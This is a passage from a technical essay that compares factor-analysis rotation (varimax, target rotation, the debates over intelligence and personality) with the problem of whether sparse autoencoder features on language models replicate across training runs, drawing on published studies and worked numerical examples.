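Rotation changes the individual loadings and factor scores, and analysts name factors from the loadings. The verbal and general columns have a congruence of 0.71, which is too low for psychologists to count them as the same factor but just above the 0.7 cut-off that many SAE researchers use.

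### Simple structure and varimax

Louis Thurstone, the psychologist who did most to develop analysis with several factors, proposed choosing the rotation that leaves as many loadings as possible at or near zero. He called the result simple structure. He said the idea met "a storm of protest from the statisticians".

The first of Thurstone's five rules is that every test should have a zero loading on at least one factor. According to *An Overview of Analytic Rotation in Exploratory Factor Analysis* (Browne, 2001), Thurstone meant this rule to define simple structure and the other four to make the position of the axes stable. Thurstone also plotted the loadings on each pair of factors and looked for two streaks of points running out from the origin, so that he could lay the axes along them. If the points filled a circle evenly, he found no position of the axes convincing unless an interpretation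 happened to seem right.

Rotating factors by hand took weeks or months, and analysts could use what they knew about the tests to decide on each turn. Computers replaced this judgment with a formula. The most popular is varimax, which Henry Kaiser published in 1958. For p tests with loadings λᵢₖ, it chooses the orthogonal rotation that maximises

V = Σₖ [ (1/p) Σᵢ λᵢₖ⁴ − ((1/p) Σᵢ λᵢₖ²)² ]

The expression in square brackets is the variance of the squared loadings in column k. It is large when a factor has some large loadings and many near zero. In the example, the squared loadings on the verbal factor are 0.64, 0.64, 0 and 0. Their variance is 0.102, so V is 0.205 for the two factors together. After the 45° rotation, every squared loading is 0.32 and V is 0. For a rotation of θ, V = 0.205 cos²(2θ), which peaks at every multiple of 90°. Rotations by these angles only swap the factors or reverse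 their signs, so varimax always yields the two abilities.

Varimax works less well when most tests depend on several factors. Thurstone built a test case by calculating 26 quantities from three measurements of each of 30 imaginary boxes. All but three of the quantities depend on at least two of the measurements, and Browne reports that varimax fails to recover the known structure. *Derivation of theory by means of factor analysis* (1967) gives another artificial example, in which the extracted factors explained a large proportion of the variance but did not match those that generated the data.

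The search for the best rotation can also stop at a solution that is better than nearby rotations but not the best overall. Browne recommends checking for this by starting from many random rotations. *Optimal vintage factor analysis with deflation varimax* (2023) proposes finding the axes one at a time instead.

Thurstone favoured oblique rotation, in which the factors may correlate. Each factor keeps a variance of 1, but the axes need not be perpendicular, which doubles the number of free choices to m(m − 1). Many psychologists find correlated factors more plausible, since people who are good at one thing are often good at others. Early computer programs tended to push oblique factors together until their correlation reached 1, a problem that Robert Jennrich and Paul Sampson solved in 1966.

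Some newer criteria aim for sparsity more directly. Liu, Wallin and colleagues (2025), in *Rotation to Sparse Loadings Using Lp Losses and Related Inference Problems*, minimise the sum of |λᵢₖ|ᵖ over all loadings, where p is here a power between 0 and 1. With p = 1, the sum in the four-test example is 3.2 for the two abilities and 4.53 after the 45° turn. This sum has the same form as the L1 penalty in a ReLU SAE, but the SAE penalises activations, which correspond to factor scores rather than loadings. Liu, Wallin and colleagues found that their method tends to outperform traditional rotations when the true loadings are sparse. An analyst cannot tell from the fit whether they are, because dense and sparse rotations fit equally well.

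Browne notes that some researchers welcomed computerised rotation as more objective because the result depended only on the choice of algorithm. But agreement among analysts who use the same criterion shows only that they share a convention. Two analysts who both run varimax on samples from the same population should get nearly the same axes, whether or not those axes correspond to anything in people's minds. Two others who both use a rule that favours a general factor will also agree with each other, but they will disagree with the first pair.

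### Intelligence and personality

From 1904 onwards, Charles Spearman argued that a single general factor, g, contributes to performance on all mental tests. In 1938 Thurstone instead reported several primary abilities, including verbal comprehension, number and spatial ability, with no general factor. Spearman reanalysed Thurstone's data the following year and found a general factor.

Ability tests nearly always correlate positively, so a more realistic version of the example would have correlations of 0.64 within each pair of tests and 0.32 between the pairs. Part of the dispute can be settled from such numbers. If one factor explained everything, the vocabulary–reading correlation times the arithmetic–geometry correlation would equal the vocabulary–arithmetic correlation times the reading–geometry correlation. The first product is 0.41 and the second is 0.10, so one factor is not enough.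 With two factors, at least three descriptions fit perfectly:

| Description | Loadings of each verbal test | Loadings of each quantitative test | Correlation between factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| General factor and contrast | 0.69, 0.40 | 0.69, −0.40 | 0 |
| Varimax | 0.77, 0.21 | 0.21, 0.77 | 0 |
| Oblique | 0.8, 0 | 0, 0.8 | 0.5 |

In the first description, the general factor accounts for 75 per cent of the explained variance. In the second, each factor accounts for 50 per cent and neither is general. An analyst who makes the first factor explain as much variance as possible will find the general factor in sample after sample, while one who uses varimax will keep finding two abilities, so each could claim to have replicated their own theory many times.

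If the primary abilities correlate in an oblique rotation, an analyst can run a second factor analysis on those correlations and extract a higher-level general factor. Thurstone suggested in 1944 that such second-order factors might reconcile the rival theories of intelligence.

A similar dispute arose in personality research. Hans Eysenck described temperament with two main axes, extraversion and neuroticism. In 1970 Jeffrey Gray proposed rotating them by 45°. One of Gray's axes, anxiety, lies halfway between neuroticism and introversion, and the other, impulsivity, lies halfway between neuroticism and extraversion. Someone with a neuroticism score of 1 and an extraversion score of −1 would have an anxiety score of 1.41 and an impulsivity score of 0. Gray later reduced the angle to about 30°.

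Both sets of axes fitted the questionnaire data equally well, so Gray had to justify his with other evidence, mainly experiments on how animals respond to punishment, reward and drugs that reduce anxiety. The two theories also made different predictions about learning, which experiments can test but correlations among questionnaire answers cannot. Eysenck expected introverts to form conditioned responses more easily in general, whereas Gray expected them to be more sensitive specifically to punishment.

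### Rotating towards a target

An analyst who already has a hypothesis can rotate the loadings towards it using target rotation, also called Procrustes rotation. The analyst writes down a target matrix B and finds the orthogonal Q that minimises the sum of squared differences between ΛQ and B. If the singular value decomposition of ΛᵀB is USVᵀ, the solution is Q = UVᵀ. Browne describes a version in which the analyst specifies only some entries of B, usually zeros.

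Target rotation can legitimately be used to compare studies. *Evaluating Replicability of Factors in the Revised NEO Personality Inventory* examines a questionnaire that measures five broad personality traits. Models that set many loadings to exactly zero did not fit the data from 229 adults very well. The paper proposed targeted rotation instead and concluded that no more than five factors were replicable.

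But high congruence after target rotation is evidence that two solutions share a subspace, not that they share axes. Rotating the general and contrast factors towards the two abilities gives a perfect match, although the two solutions looked quite different before. Similarly, a personality study that rotates its factors towards published ones can show that a five-dimensional space replicates, but it gives much less reason to prefer extraversion and neuroticism to Gray's axes within that space.

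The method can also produce a resemblance where none exists. John Horn in 1967, and Lloyd Humphreys and colleagues in 1969, showed that an analyst can rotate factors from random data until they resemble a hypothesis. A rough calculation gives an idea of the size of the effect. For N tests and r factors, rotating random loadings towards an equally random target raises their average congruence from zero to about

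0.85 √(r/N)

as long as N is several times r. With 20 tests and five factors, that is about 0.4. Oblique rotation or a partly open target would give the analyst more freedom and an even closer match.

*Pairwise Target Rotation for Factor Models* (Tuazon, Abubo and Olea, 2026) addresses a different weakness, that researchers rarely know what numbers to put in the target. Its method needs only a measure of how similar each pair of questionnaire items is, for example in meaning, and looks for the rotation in which similar items have similar loadings. In simulations, it recovered the true structure better than classical orthogonal rotations when item similarity was a good guide to the loadings.

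They also applied it to real questionnaires, where high agreement between loadings and wording supported a link between the items' meaning and psychological traits. Since the rotation maximises this agreement, some agreement would appear even without a link. Shuffling the item similarities and rotating again would show how much agreement to expect by chance.

### Aligning one SAE with another

In an SAE, the direct counterpart of factor rotation mixes the features, replacing the dictionary D with DQ and the code z with Qᵀz. The reconstruction stays the same, but a code with 64 active features would usually turn into one with thousands, so the sparsity requirement rules out most such rotations. If a comparison allowed this mixing, even two unrelated dictionaries could match almost perfectly, provided that each had many more features than dimensions and spread them evenly over the space.

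The other kind of rotation turns the whole activation space, including every feature direction. Two SAEs trained on the same layer of the same model already share coordinates, so neither needs to be rotated before they are compared. Two separately trained base models have different coordinates, so a researcher may well want to find the rotation that best aligns one dictionary with the other. A rotation in 768 dimensions has 294,528 free angles.

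The formula for random loadings also applies here, with N as the number of feature pairs and r as the number of dimensions. If we pair up all the features of two random dictionaries with 16,384 features each, rotating one dictionary towards the other would raise the average cosine from zero to about 0.18. The risk of spurious agreement is much greater if the alignment uses only a small set of trusted pairs. With 768 random pairs in 768 dimensions, the formula no longer holds exactly, but the average cosine would reach about 0.75. Two unrelated dictionaries would then exceed the usual cut-off of 0.7 for agreement, at least on the pairs used for the alignment.

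A researcher can guard against this by fitting the rotation on some pairs of features and measuring agreement on others. If the dictionaries are unrelated, agreement on the other pairs should fall to about zero. If the pairs were chosen by searching for the best matches, the random baseline needs the same search and rotation.

Language researchers have used rotations this way with more success. Word embeddings represent each word as a vector, and embeddings trained on different languages have different coordinates. *Rotate King to get Queen* (2019) calls aligning these embeddings the most famous use of orthogonal transformations in this area. Researchers can easily check the alignment on words not used to fit it, because each word's vector should be close to its translation's. SAE features have no equivalent of a bilingual dictionary, but a researcher could check whether aligned features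 are active on the same texts.

### Rotated word embeddings

AI researchers used factor rotation several years before SAEs became popular. In *Rotated Word Vector Representations and their Interpretability*, Park, Bak and Oh (2017) treated a table of word embeddings as a matrix of loadings, with words in place of tests and embedding dimensions in place of factors. The table covered 306,491 words from Wikipedia in 300 dimensions. They rotated two common types of embedding, skip-gram and GloVe, using varimax and three related criteria in both orthogonal and oblique versions.

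Orthogonal rotation left the cosine between any two words unchanged, as the algebra implies. The skip-gram embeddings' correlation with human judgments of word similarity stayed at 0.374, and their scores on analogy questions did not change. Oblique rotation does not preserve angles, and it raised the correlation to about 0.42.

Rotation made the axes much easier to label. Before rotation, five words with high values on one axis were "householder", "asked", "indicted", "there" and "ethnic". Afterward, one axis had "twitter", "facebook", "youtube", "myspace" and "internet", and another had "pennsylvania", "ohio", "maryland", "philadelphia" and "illinois".

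Park and colleagues measured the improvement by adapting the word intrusion test. In the standard version, a person sees the five top words of an axis and an intruder that ranks low on it, and tries to pick out the intruder. They considered human judges impractical for so many axes and conditions, so they instead divided the average distance from the intruder to the five words by the average distance among the five words. A higher ratio means the intruder stands out more.

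| Embedding | Before rotation | Best orthogonal rotation | Sparse vectors with 3,000 dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skip-gram | 1.26 | 1.60 | 1.09 |
| GloVe | 1.10 | 1.29 | 1.05 |

The last column shows an alternative method that represents each word with ten times as many dimensions and makes most of the values zero. Rotation did better on this measure without adding dimensions.

Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2021), in *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP*, object that replacing people with a formula largely invalidates the test, because the distances come from the same embeddings that determined the top words. The higher ratio does imply that groups of words lie along common directions, like Thurstone's streaks, because every rotation would score about the same if the words formed an even, round cloud. But the ratio doesn't measure whether people would see a shared meaning in each group.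 The example words suggest that they often would, although a few examples are weak evidence for 300 axes.

In Park and colleagues' best skip-gram rotation, the more coherent one end of an axis was, the less coherent the other end tended to be, with a correlation of −0.73. Using only the end with the larger values raised the ratio from 1.60 to 2.44. An ordinary SAE avoids this problem because its activations cannot be negative, so each feature has only one end to interpret.

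A rotation also cannot produce more axes than the space has dimensions. If a network represents thousands of features in a space of 768 dimensions, as the superposition hypothesis suggests, no rotation can give each feature its own axis.

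## How sparsity can fix the choice of axes, and when it fails

Rotating the factors leaves every correlation unchanged, but data contain more information than their correlations. If the factors do not follow a normal distribution, the shape of the cloud of data points can single out one set of axes. Sparse factors, which are zero in most cases, give the cloud a very distinctive shape. SAEs may therefore be able to avoid the rotation problem, though this depends on assumptions that real activations may not meet.

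### Round clouds and streaks

Suppose that two factor scores, a and b, are independent and normal, each with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The probability density of a pair of scores is proportional to

e^(−a²/2) × e^(−b²/2) = e^(−(a² + b²)/2)

The right-hand side depends only on the distance from the origin, so the cloud of points looks the same after any rotation. According to a theorem that Rohe and Zeng trace to James Clerk Maxwell in 1860, independent scores form such a cloud only if they are normally distributed.

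Now suppose a and b are independent and each is zero in 90 per cent of cases. Both are zero in 81 per cent of cases, exactly one is nonzero in 18 per cent, and both are nonzero in 1 per cent. Nearly all the points away from the origin therefore lie on one of the axes, and a plot shows the two streaks that Thurstone looked for by eye. Only these axes give independent scores. Rotating them by 45° gives (a + b)/√2 and (a − b)/√2, which are uncorrelated but not independent, because whenever one is nonzero the other nearly always has the same absolute value.

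Independent component analysis (ICA) uses this fact to separate mixed signals, such as the voices in a recording. Pierre Comon showed in 1994 that if the sources are independent and at most one is normally distributed, a noiseless linear mixture determines them up to order, sign and scale. He assumed at least as many observed variables as sources.

Rohe and Zeng argue that varimax had been doing much the same thing for decades. Their explanation uses kurtosis, the average fourth power of a variable's distance from its mean, divided by its squared variance. A normal variable has a kurtosis of 3. If the nonzero values of a and b are themselves normal with a mean of 0, each score has a kurtosis of 30. After the 45° rotation, each has 16.5, because mixing independent variables brings them closer to normal. For scores of fixed variance, varimax maximises the total kurtosis, which is 60 at the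 original axes and 33 halfway between them. For normal factors the total is 6 at every angle, so varimax can't identify the original axes.

Rohe and Zeng prove that if the factors are independent and have a kurtosis above 3, applying varimax to the principal components recovers the true factors, apart from order and sign, as the amount of data grows. They also show that any variable that is zero in more than five sixths of cases has a kurtosis above 3 (unless it is always zero or its fourth moment is infinite). Thurstone was therefore unknowingly testing for non-normality when he searched for zeros. In a table of 300,000 New York Times articles and 102,660 words, the main components show clear streaks, and varimax lines the streaks up with the axes.

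The independence assumption is strong. Psychologists expect abilities to correlate, and an "algebra" feature should be active mainly where a "mathematics" feature could be too. *Optimal vintage factor analysis with deflation varimax*, which finds the axes one at a time, also assumes independence and high kurtosis. *Discussion of "Vintage factor analysis with Varimax performs statistical inference"* (2022) derives conditions under which varimax works or fails as the kurtosis approaches that of a normal distribution or the number of factors grows. The number of factors matters here because an SAE has thousands of features.

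An SAE's codes cannot show whether the underlying sources are sparse. A TopK SAE with 16,384 features and k = 64 produces codes that are 99.6 per cent zeros for any data, even isotropic Gaussian data. Rotation does not force zeros, so streaks in rotated scores are evidence about the data.

### Sparse loadings and sparse scores

Thurstone wanted sparse loadings, with each test depending on only some of the factors. SAEs are trained to have sparse scores, with only a few features active on each token, though a feature's direction may have nonzero components in every activation dimension. Neither kind of sparsity implies the other. In the example of two abilities and four tests, half the loadings are zero, but practically every student has a nonzero score on both abilities.

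Sparse loadings can fix the factors even when the factors are normal, because they leave traces in the correlations. Sturma, in *Matching-Criterion for Identifiability in Sparse Factor Analysis*, gives an example with five socio-economic variables and two uncorrelated factors. Population and employment depend only on factor 1, while services depend on both factors. Suppose that their loadings on factor 1 are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5. The correlations are then 0.72 between population and employment, 0.45 between population and services, and 0.40 between employment and services. An analyst who knows where the zeros are can work backwards:

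0.72 × 0.45 / 0.40 = 0.81 = 0.9²

This gives the loading of population on factor 1, except for its sign, and the other loadings follow.

But zeros do not always determine the loadings. In the four-test example, only vocabulary and reading measure verbal ability. Their correlation of 0.64 could come from loadings of 0.8 and 0.8, or from 0.9 and 0.71 with different unique variances. For up to seven variables and three factors, Sturma counts 562 patterns of zeros that meet a basic requirement on where the zeros fall. Only 174 of them determine the loadings up to sign for almost all values. An exploratory analyst also has to find the pattern first.

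If superposition is right, there is little reason to expect sparse loadings in a language model, because each feature has its own direction, which need not line up with a few neurons. Rotating the whole activation space would make sparse loadings dense but leave the scores, which are the SAE's codes, unchanged. The case for SAEs therefore depends on sparse scores.

### More directions than dimensions

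Comon's result does not cover dictionaries with more directions than dimensions. For these, Song and colleagues start from the spark condition. A dictionary D meets it at sparsity k if two codes with at most k active entries can give the same vector only when they are the same code:

Dz = Dz′ implies z = z′

Two such codes can differ in up to 2k entries, so the condition holds exactly when every set of 2k directions is linearly independent, meaning that none of them is a combination of the others. This is possible only if 2k is no larger than the number of dimensions.

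The toy dictionary with directions d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (0, 1) and d₃ = (0.6, 0.8) meets the condition for k = 1, since no two of its directions lie on the same line. It fails the condition for k = 2 because the vector (1.2, 1.7) has two codes with two active entries each, 1.2d₁ + 1.7d₂ and 0.1d₂ + 2d₃.

The spark condition concerns codes for a known dictionary, but Hillar and Sommer (2011) proved in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?* that it can also make the dictionary itself unique. Suppose a dictionary meets the condition and has produced enough suitably varied data. Then any other dictionary of the same size that reproduces the data exactly, with at most k active entries per vector, must contain the same directions, differing only in their order and scale (including sign).

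When k = 1, every data vector lies along one direction of the dictionary, so any other dictionary that fits the data must contain that direction too. When k = 2, the data made from features 1 and 2 fill one plane, and the data made from features 1 and 3 fill another. The two planes meet along the direction of feature 1. Any other dictionary that fits the data must reproduce the same planes, and therefore the same lines where they meet.

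The amount of data required comes from a counting argument. With 16 features and k = 3, there are 560 possible combinations of active features. A rival dictionary might spread the vectors from one combination over its own 560 combinations. With 3 × 560 = 1,680 vectors, at least three must end up in the same one, which is enough to fix a three-dimensional subspace. Covering all 560 combinations takes 560 × 1,680 = 940,800 chosen codes, or in general

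N = k × (number of combinations)²

Song and colleagues' synthetic test has 16 features and k = 3 but only 50,000 samples. This shortfall matters less because Hillar and Sommer's second result, for random codes, needs only k + 1 vectors from each combination of k features, or 2,240 in total here. If the 50,000 samples are spread at random, each combination gets about 89 vectors, so practically every combination will have the necessary four.

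No real training set comes close to either figure. Song and colleagues trained TopK SAEs with 16,384 features on 500 million tokens of Pythia-160M activations, and the runs agreed best at k = 20. There are about 10⁶⁶ ways to choose 20 features from 16,384. Hillar and Sommer note that dictionary learning succeeds in computer experiments with less data than their bounds require, but there is no proof that it does so at this scale.

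### What the theorem does and does not guarantee

Song and colleagues list three conditions under which the theorem applies to TopK SAEs. The codes must have at most k active entries, which is true by design. The reconstruction error must be close to zero on data that include the required codes. The encoder must also pass a round-trip test, in which decoding any k-sparse code and encoding the result returns the same code. Passing this test implies the spark condition, because if two different k-sparse codes produced the same vector, the encoder could recover only one of them.

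*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* found that TopK SAEs on real language models leave a substantial share of the variance unexplained, so they do not meet the second condition. The 2025 preprint of Song and colleagues' *Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs* said TopK is consistent because its training directly optimises for what the theorem requires. The more careful published version treats high agreement on language models as evidence of approximate consistency, not as a formal guarantee.

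These conditions guarantee that every exact solution has the same dictionary, but the dictionary may still be unique when they fail. Another experiment by Song and colleagues used 40 true features in eight dimensions, with eight active at a time. The spark condition cannot hold there, because it would require 16 independent directions in an eight-dimensional space, and a typical vector has about 77 million exact codes with eight active entries. Yet TopK SAEs recovered the true directions best when k was also eight. The overall shape of the data may still have contained some information about the directions, even though no single vector had a unique code.

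Even a unique solution may be hard to find. Hillar and Sommer leave open when training converges. Paulo and Belrose attribute the differences between their runs to the many local optima of the SAE loss, which are solutions better than those nearby but not the best overall. We can learn little about runs that stop elsewhere from a theorem about the best solution.

Squires and Ravikumar (2026), in *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction*, put ICA and dictionary learning into one framework. They treat concepts as unobserved variables that generate the activations, and ask which other sets of concepts would generate the same distribution of activations. On this view, choosing an SAE design means implicitly assuming something about how concepts are distributed. We can expect two runs to agree only if that assumption rules out every alternative except a relabelling of the same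 concepts.

### Experiments with known features

In synthetic data, researchers can compare a learned dictionary with the true one and with dictionaries from other seeds. Song and colleagues call the comparison with the true dictionary GT-MCC, and it works like PW-MCC, their measure of agreement between runs.

| Setting | True features | Learned features | Recovery of true features | Agreement between runs |
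|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matched, TopK | 16 | 16 | 0.97 | Similar to recovery |
| Matched, standard (ReLU with L1) | 16 | 16 | 0.63 | Similar to recovery |
| Too wide, TopK | 80 | 160 | 0.95 | 0.77 |
| Too narrow, TopK | 800 | 80 | 0.75 | 0.60 |

In the matched setting, recovery by the standard SAE peaked at 0.72 during training and then fell to 0.63. By a rough calculation, two random dictionaries of 16 directions in eight dimensions would score about 0.6 after matching, so by the end the standard SAE had recovered almost nothing. But the test suited TopK unusually well, because every vector had exactly three active features and the TopK SAE kept exactly three.

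The SAE that was too wide found nearly all the true features, but its runs agreed much less. Song and colleagues explain that it learns several near-copies of a true feature, and different runs learn different copies. The scores also differ because recovery uses only the 80 learned features that best match the true ones, while agreement includes all 160. Low agreement therefore does not by itself show that an SAE has missed the true features.

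The SAE that was too narrow had room for only a tenth of the features. A version of this experiment in 20 dimensions gave nearly the same scores, 0.74 and 0.62. With 800 true directions available as matches, 80 random directions would score about 0.67 for recovery, so a score of 0.74 is only slightly better than chance. An SAE for a language model may well be too narrow in the same way, since nobody knows how many features the model has.

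Real features also differ greatly in how often they are active. When Song and colleagues made some groups of synthetic features more common than others, a narrow SAE gave the common groups more than their proportional share of its dictionary and recovered them better. Similarly, in TopK SAEs on Pythia-160M, features active at most 2.4 times per million tokens had an average cosine of 0.51 with their partners in another run, compared with 0.96 for the most common features. In 500 million training tokens, each rare feature was active about 50 to 1,200 times, which may be too few examples to determine a direction in 768 dimensions.

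### TopK or ReLU

On language models, Song and colleagues again found the highest agreement with TopK:

| Design | Pythia-160M, 16,384 features | Gemma 2 2B, 65,536 features |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| BatchTopK | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| Gated | 0.74 | 0.70 |
| Matryoshka BatchTopK | 0.63 | 0.58 |
| JumpReLU | 0.49 | 0.74 |
| Standard (ReLU with L1) | 0.47 | 0.57 |

Paulo and Belrose reached the opposite conclusion about TopK and ReLU in their comparison on GPT-2. So did Gerasimov and colleagues, who found almost no unstable features in ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty, but these SAEs explained less of the variance than TopK SAEs did.

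The choice of measure could explain much of the conflict. PW-MCC averages over every feature, including those that are never active, and Song and colleagues' standard SAEs had more of these dead features than their TopK SAEs. We should not expect a dead feature to point the same way in two runs. If 47 per cent of a standard SAE's features were dead and matched at 0.1, while the active ones matched at 0.8, the average would be 0.47, the value for Pythia-160M. The active features could then be about as consistent as those of the TopK SAEs. Song and colleagues do not report the average for active features alone, so this explanation is unconfirmed.

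Differences in sparsity may matter too. Paulo and Belrose compared the designs at similar sparsity, whereas Song and colleagues used each design's best setting. On Pythia-160M, both TopK and the standard SAE did best at the sparsest setting tried, so both might have scored higher at an even sparser one. TopK's stability is very sensitive to sparsity. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that after training on a billion tokens, about 64 per cent of features were stable across seeds at k = 64 and 56 per cent at k = 128, but almost none at k = 256. A study that used a large k would therefore find TopK unstable regardless of which design it was compared with.

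Width is a less likely explanation, because Gerasimov and colleagues used 16,384 features in their main experiments, as did Song and colleagues on Pythia-160M. But the two studies used different base models and layers, and JumpReLU's rise from 0.49 to 0.74 shows how much a design's result can change between models.

An SAE can become more stable by leaving out whatever is hard to reproduce across seeds, but its reconstruction then gets worse. In the extreme case, an SAE that represented only the few strongest patterns in the activations might agree perfectly across seeds and still explain little. This may partly account for Gerasimov and colleagues' ReLU result. Song and colleagues saw no strong trade-off between reconstruction and agreement in their experiments, but they do not rule one out elsewhere.

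Neither design has been shown to be more stable in general. The synthetic result does not establish which is more stable in language models, because nobody knows whether they activate a fixed number of features on each token. A fair test would train both designs on the same activations, with the same width, average sparsity and explained variance, and would report active features separately.

### Constraints that find axes and constraints that choose them

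Several methods make SAEs more consistent by restricting the solutions that training can reach. The restriction may help training find axes that are present in the data, or it may just make every run choose the same arbitrary solution, as two analysts will when they use the same rotation rule. To tell these apart, one could train the same SAEs on artificial vectors drawn from a normal distribution with the same correlations as the real activations. Such data have no streaks, so if the restriction raised agreement between runs as much as it does on real activations, the gain would come from making the same arbitrary choice.

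Archetypal SAEs, which Thomas Fel and colleagues introduced in 2025 for vision models, require each feature direction to be a weighted average of data points. A relaxed version allows small departures from this rule. The restriction keeps features close to what the network represents. But if every run uses the same set of points, some of the agreement between runs is built in, much as it is when runs share their starting weights. Choosing new points for each run would remove this built-in agreement.

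The restriction can also exclude the true directions. Suppose two features with directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) are always active together, and the data range from (1, 0.5) to (0.5, 1). Every weighted average of these points lies between them, so the restriction rules out both true directions. Song and colleagues similarly mention that such constraints may trade some representational power for stability.

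Another approach, which Gerasimov and colleagues attribute to Wang and colleagues, orders the features by requiring the first few to reconstruct the activations as well as they can, then a larger group that includes them, and so on. This keeps the same features in the same order across training runs, but matching already deals with order. More importantly, it affects which features the SAE learns. Like a rotation rule that always puts a general ability factor first, ordering can make the results repeatable without showing that the first features are more real than the alternatives.

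Matryoshka SAEs also require smaller, nested groups of features to reconstruct the activations on their own. This requirement does not always improve agreement. In Song and colleagues' table, agreement was lower when it was added to BatchTopK, at 0.63 instead of 0.77 on Pythia-160M and 0.58 instead of 0.74 on Gemma.

Mutual Feature Regularization, a method by Marks and colleagues, trains several SAEs together with an objective that favors similar features. Agreement among these SAEs is therefore not evidence that the features are well defined, because the objective favors it. A fairer test would train several such groups independently and compare SAEs from different groups.

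Jedryszek and Crook added a penalty on the sum of the squared weights to TopK SAEs. Rotating a set of features leaves this sum unchanged, so the penalty alone cannot affect the choice of axes. Any effect on the axes must come from the penalty's interaction with the sparsity rule, or from which features survive training.

Jedryszek and Crook suspect that the penalty works mainly by finding a suitable dictionary size, since most of the features stop working. This would fit Paulo and Belrose's finding that smaller SAEs share a larger proportion of their features. One test would be to train an ordinary SAE with only as many features as survived and see whether its runs agree as closely. Jedryszek and Crook leave that comparison to future work.

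They do offer some evidence beyond agreement between seeds. When they used features to steer the model's output, a language model judged 13.0 per cent of attempts successful with the penalty and 6.3 per cent without it. However, they steered only with features that had a valid automatic explanation, which included all 300 sampled features without the penalty but only 185 of 300 with it. If the other 115 had all failed, the success rate with the penalty would have been 8.0 per cent, so much of the apparent improvement may come from leaving out features without a valid explanation.

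## Unstable features inside subspaces that repeat

If sparsity does not determine the axes, two SAEs may use different directions to describe the same part of activation space. Many of their features would then fail to match one to one, even though both SAEs represent the same subspace. Gerasimov and colleagues argue that this often explains why features differ between seeds, and they trained 96 SAEs to test this.

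### Ninety-six runs on GPT-2

All 96 were TopK SAEs with 16,384 features. They were trained on the same billion activation vectors from layer 7 of GPT-2, in the same order, so they differed only in their starting weights. For each feature in one SAE, Gerasimov and colleagues counted how many of the other 95 SAEs contained a feature with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to it. Dividing that count by 95 estimates the feature's reappearance probability. They used the nearest neighbour in each run, but one-to-one matching gave almost the same matches.

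The average probability was about 0.75. Gerasimov and colleagues call a feature stable if its probability is at least 0.95 (91 or more of the 95 runs) and unstable if it is at most 0.05 (four or fewer). About 52 per cent of the features were stable and 10 per cent unstable, so the remaining 38 per cent must have averaged roughly 0.6. Another table in the paper gives 45 and 8 per cent for what looks like the same setting. Fewer runs could explain the difference, because with fewer than 20 comparisons a feature has to match in every run to count as stable and in none to count as unstable.

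The runs shared their texts and their order, so Gerasimov and colleagues tested whether the data alone produced the agreement. They trained the same kind of SAE on a GPT-2 with random weights. The stable group collapsed and unstable features dominated across a wide range of cosine cut-offs, which suggests that the data alone was not enough. Automatic explanations of the random network's features could still get high scores, so those scores would not have revealed the instability.

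As the training data grew from 10 million to 10 billion tokens, the unstable share fell and then levelled off near 8 per cent, while the stable share kept rising slowly. Some of the disagreement in studies with shorter training runs therefore comes from unfinished training, but apparently not all of it.

The type of SAE made more difference:

| SAE type | Active features per token | Variance explained | Unstable | Stable |
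|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 | 62 | 83.3% | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| | 91 | 85.6% | 0.6% | 76.4% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 5.3% | 61.9% |
| | 48 | 88.2% | 8.0% | 56.0% |
| | 64 | 89.2% | 9.8% | 52.2% |
| | 80 | 90.2% | 11.8% | 49.9% |
| BatchTopK | 64 | 89.2% | 9.7% | 52.3% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 87.6% | 2.8% | 71.6% |
| JumpReLU | 29 | 84.1% | 4.9% | 62.4% |
| | 58 | 88.4% | 3.4% | 62.0% |
| | 93 | 90.2% | 3.8% | 60.2% |

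HierarchicalTopK trains one dictionary to work at several values of k. Gerasimov and colleagues compare ReLU and TopK at similar sparsity and see a trade-off between stability and reconstruction. The table also includes SAEs with similar reconstruction but different sparsity. JumpReLU with 93 active features explains as much variance as TopK with 80 and has a third as many unstable features. ReLU with 91 explains close to as much variance as TopK with 32 and has about a ninth as many unstable features. In these pairs, the trade-off is between stability and sparsity.

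### What the unstable features contribute

Unstable features were active on 0.18 per cent of tokens on average, less than half the rate of stable ones. Automatic explanations usually described them by spelling, for example "the substring 'Tor' at the start of words". The word "substring" appeared in 39 per cent of explanations for unstable features and 11 per cent for stable ones, while "phrase" appeared in 4 and 32 per cent respectively. Given only the explanations, with anonymous labels and 100 examples to learn from, GPT-5 sorted another 100 features into the two groups with 88 per cent accuracy.

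To compare how much stable and unstable features matter, Gerasimov and colleagues set features from each group to zero and measured the effect on the SAE's reconstruction. They also fed the altered reconstruction back into GPT-2 to see how much worse it predicted the next token. Because unstable features activate less often, they removed four of them for every stable one. At the average rates, this removes about 1.6 times as many activations from the unstable group, yet removing the unstable features did much less damage on both measures. Stable features tend to have more of the very large activations, which probably explains part of the gap.

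These results suggest discarding unstable features and keeping the rest. Gerasimov and colleagues did something similar. They pooled the features of many SAEs, removed near-duplicates and built a new SAE from the 16,384 features most likely to reappear. After brief further training on about 2 million tokens, it explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary SAE and had far fewer unstable features. An SAE built from the features least likely to reappear did worse than one trained from random weights for the same number of tokens.

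On SAEBench, the pooled SAE scored 0.673 for classifying texts using a single feature, compared with 0.656 for the ordinary SAE. It scored slightly lower on two tests that remove features. Based on Chanin's repeated evaluations, two SAEs must differ by at least 0.035 to count as different. The classification gain is about half that, so it is not evidence of an improvement.

Pooling resembles how psychologists build a questionnaire by trying many items and keeping those that give consistent results. But the further training made some of the selected features less likely to reappear. Gerasimov and colleagues conclude that the less stable directions can help with reconstruction and are not just random artefacts.

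### The same subspace from different directions

Suppose one run uses two perpendicular directions in a plane, and another run uses the same pair rotated by an angle θ. The absolute cosines between old and new directions are |cos θ| and |sin θ|. The larger of the two is lowest at 45°, where both equal about 0.707. With a cut-off of 0.7, every direction would therefore still count as found, though only just at 45°.

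In three dimensions this no longer holds. Take three perpendicular directions d₁, d₂ and d₃, and let a second run use

- e₁ = −⅓d₁ + ⅔d₂ + ⅔d₃
- e₂ = ⅔d₁ − ⅓d₂ + ⅔d₃
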